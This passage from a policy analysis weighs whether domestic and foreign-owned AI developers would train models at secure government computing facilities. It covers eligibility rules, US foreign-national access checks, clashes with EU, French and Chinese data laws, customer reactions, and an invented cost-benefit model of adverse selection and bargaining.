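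A firm can accept a place only if it is eligible, and European schemes generally base eligibility on where a company works or is registered. UKRI, Britain's public research funder, offers 20,000 GPU-hours to small and medium-sized businesses registered in the United Kingdom, and a foreign group's British subsidiary can register like any other company. Sovereign AI asks applicants to show substantive AI research in Britain, and does due diligence on those it selects. One of its first six recipients, Odyssey, also operates in California. For the EU's older supercomputers, EuroHPC JU accepts applicants from more than 40 countries and territories, including Israel, Tunisia and Türkiye.

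The United States is more open to foreign firms than they might expect. INCITE accepts companies based abroad, does not require them to work with Americans and does not consider citizenship when it makes awards. About 10–15% of its reviewers are based outside the country. If a foreign firm is awarded computing time, its employees must still meet the rules in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), which also apply to people who connect remotely.

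Under the department's rules, nationality depends on birthplace and employer as well as citizenship. The department would therefore treat an engineer at a Danish company as a Chinese national if they were a Danish citizen born in China. It would treat a Danish-born engineer the same way if they worked for a company based in China. People linked to a "country of risk" such as China must pass checks against government records before getting access, and the department recommends applying at least 45 days ahead. Approval lasts at most two years. Researchers who use open science facilities under a standard user agreement are exempt from an additional review for sensitive technologies, but they must still pass the basic checks.

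These rules may also affect an American start-up, because the department treats everyone without US citizenship or nationality as a foreign national, including permanent residents. A start-up with ten engineers, four of them foreign nationals, could easily face some of the same delays as a Danish company.

A facility built to SL5 would probably resemble a weapons laboratory more than an open science centre, and weapons laboratories have much stricter access rules. Citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea may not enter the non-public areas of Los Alamos, Livermore or Sandia unless the energy secretary, or the head of the agency that runs those laboratories, grants a waiver. The waiver must include a written statement to Congress that admitting the person serves national security. The American Institute of Physics reports that Marco Rubio, then a senator, wanted a similar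 ban at all Energy Department laboratories, but Congress did not adopt it. The *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (2026), a draft bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would bar certain foreign nationals from national laboratories. A foreign-owned tenant therefore has to consider whether its staff might lose access partway through a project.

Other rules apply to the company itself:

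- ACCESS (2025) excludes anyone associated with several US government lists, including the Commerce Department's list of companies subject to special export controls and the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.
- The U.S. Code's *Award of certain contracts to entities controlled by a foreign government* bars such companies from Defense Department contracts, and from the Energy Department's national-security contracts, if the work requires certain kinds of secret information. Private foreign owners fall outside this ban, and it isn't clear that renting computers would count as such a contract. It could still prevent a state-controlled tenant from receiving secret warnings about hackers, which are one of the attractions of a government facility.

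Nationality rules can also make it harder for a tenant to have its own engineer watch whenever the host's technicians open a server. Berkeley Lab's *Confidential, sensitive and proprietary info* says that NERSC's machines contain proprietary technology from the supercomputer maker Cray, which foreign nationals cannot access without an export licence. A Danish company might therefore have to hire an American engineer for this job.

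The terms may soon change for everybody. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is meant to give researchers an AI platform that uses the Department of Energy's computers and data. Carlton Fields' *Launching the Genesis Mission* says officials must write clear policies on ownership, licensing and trade secrets, which start-ups would welcome. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the order also requires strong vetting of outside users, which would probably affect foreign-owned firms most. Procedures were already tightening. Berkeley Lab (2026) says the department moved some approvals to an earlier stage in late 2025.

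### Orders from two governments

A foreign-owned tenant's home state could forbid what the host demands. The European Commission warns that foreign laws on access to data may conflict with the EU's data-protection rules and fundamental rights.

The clearest conflict comes from Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It says that a foreign court's or agency's order to hand over personal data generally has no force in the EU unless it is based on an international agreement, such as a legal-assistance treaty. Other articles still permit some transfers. A company that breaks the rules on transfers can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

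Article 48 protects only personal data, so it would do little for a model trained on pictures of bridges and more for one trained on customers' messages. The EU's data-protection authorities said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, so a company would have to check whether anyone could extract personal details from the weights.

A European tenant might face a legal problem before any order arrived, because it needs a legal basis to send personal data to the United States. Many companies rely on standard clauses written by the European Commission, under which the recipient promises to tell the sender about government demands where the law allows, and to challenge demands that appear unlawful. The login notice at Oak Ridge lets staff pass any file to other agencies at their own discretion. It is hard to see how a laboratory could accept the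 clauses in good faith while operating under that notice.

France also has a blocking statute, which forbids companies to give foreign authorities economic, industrial or technical information for use as evidence unless a treaty allows it. Offenders face up to six months in prison. In 1987 the US Supreme Court held that American judges may order disclosure despite this law. French prosecutors have rarely used it, so judges tend to doubt that a company will be punished in France for complying with their orders.

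China's controls begin earlier, before data leaves the country. Its Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. Separate rules require a security assessment before a company sends "important data" abroad, and a licence before it exports certain technologies. A Chinese-owned developer might need both to move its training data and code into an American facility, and Chinese officials would have obvious reasons to refuse. China can also order the firm's employees to help Chinese intelligence services. This would give American officials a reason to inspect this tenant more closely than others, which raises its *q*.

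Blocking laws help less against a state host, because it may be able to get the files without ordering anyone to produce them. In that case, the laws would work mainly by punishing the company for putting its data there. For a firm subject to such laws, *C* includes legal advice, official permissions and possibly a fine.

### Customers at home

A foreign-owned firm may also have to explain to its customers why it trains its models on another government's computers. Cosine, another of the six British start-ups, builds coding software for defence and other regulated industries, where the UK government says foreign-built AI is "off the table". Cosine's co-founder, Yang Li, welcomed the state's computers because the company could train its model on British infrastructure for the first time.

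Such a company gains customers by using its own government's machines and would probably lose them by using an American facility, even a safer one. In the invented example, if a domestic start-up gained $3 million of business instead of losing $3 million, its total cost would fall from $10 million to $4 million. A foreign-owned firm with similar customers might lose far more than the $10 million assumed for it. A company that makes tools for shops or advertisers would have less to worry about.

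### A facility full of the wrong tenants

In both invented cases, theft and state access cause equal losses. If *V* stands for that loss, the firm's net gain from moving in is

*S* − *C* − *D* + (*p*₀ − *p*₁ − *q*) × *V*.

A more valuable model strengthens the case for the state host only if *q* is smaller than the fall in the risk of theft, which is 7 percentage points in the examples. The start-up's added exposure, *q*, is 2 points, so every extra $100 million of value adds $5 million to its net gain. For the foreign-owned firm, *q* is 8 points, so the same increase in value subtracts $1 million.

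This could leave a host with the tenants who need it least. For example, five domestic developers might each gain $12 million from moving in, after subtracting compliance costs and lost business but before accounting for theft and state access. Each expects the risk of theft to fall by 7 percentage points. The table shows their net gains, in millions of dollars, under three hypothetical offers.

| Value at risk | Added exposure of 10 points | The same, with an extra $10 million discount | Added exposure of 8 points, no extra discount |
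|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10.5 | 20.5 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 9 | 19 | 11 |
| 200 | 6 | 16 | 10 |
| 500 | −3 | 7 | 7 |
| 1,000 | −18 | −8 | 2 |

Under the first offer, three of the five developers accept, but the facility protects only $350 million of the $1.85 billion at risk, or 19%. The discount brings in a fourth developer and costs the host $40 million across the four, but the developer with more than half the total value still refuses. If the host instead cuts the added exposure by 2 points, all five accept. So a host that wants to protect the most valuable models should probably spend money on safeguards against itself before it cuts the price again.

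Real developers would not all face the same risks. A state would want a powerful model more than a weak one, but so would foreign thieves, so a secure building might reduce the risk of theft by more than 7 points for the most valuable models. The largest companies can also afford better security, which leaves them less to gain from moving. If an intelligence agency's secret copy would hurt the firm only half as much as a competitor's theft, the firm could tolerate up to 14 points of added exposure before having a more valuable model counted against the host.

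There is some evidence against this selection effect. The developers of the most valuable models have already put finished models on government machines, and Nolan reports that the developers at the White House meeting agreed to the new review system. During the review, models are to stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs. But a finished model exposes much less than a whole research record, and a developer may agree because it worries about how the government would treat it if it declined.

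### Is the fear a bargaining position?

A developer loses nothing by complaining about state access, and the host might respond with a lower price or better terms. Even a developer that would happily sign the standard contract therefore has a good reason to say that it won't. The long queue for British computing supports the suspicion that such refusals are insincere, as does the worry among smaller American laboratories about being left out of the government's review system.

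A firm's requests can help a host judge whether it fears copying or is bargaining for a lower price. A firm that fears copying should want its own encryption keys, visible logs and a right to leave with its files, and should be willing to pay something for them. If it shows no interest in these and asks for a discount, it is more likely to be bargaining. This test is imperfect, because a firm that thinks no safeguard can stop a determined government might rationally prefer money. A firm may also be both frightened and bargaining. If it fears that the host will change the terms halfway through a run, it has good reason to bargain hard before it moves in.

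Exaggerated fear can still keep firms out of a facility, because *q* is the firm's own estimate. Suppose the true added exposure for the invented foreign-owned firm were 1%. Its costs would be $21 million and its benefits $26 million, so it should accept. If its directors believe the figure is 8%, they refuse, and the firm forgoes a net benefit of $5 million because they fear access that the host never planned.

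Directors may refuse even when they trust the host. Suppose they accept the 1% estimate but their customers at home do not, and the expected loss of business rises from $10 million to $16 million. The firm's costs are then $27 million, just enough to make it decline. A company can accidentally lose business this way while bargaining, because customers also hear what it or its trade association tells legislators about the dangers of state hosting.

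A host that suspects a bluff therefore risks more by refusing a tenant its own keys and a copy of the access logs than by granting them. The host loses some convenience if it grants them to a bluffing tenant, but it may lose one of the developers it built the facility to protect if it refuses a tenant whose fear is real.
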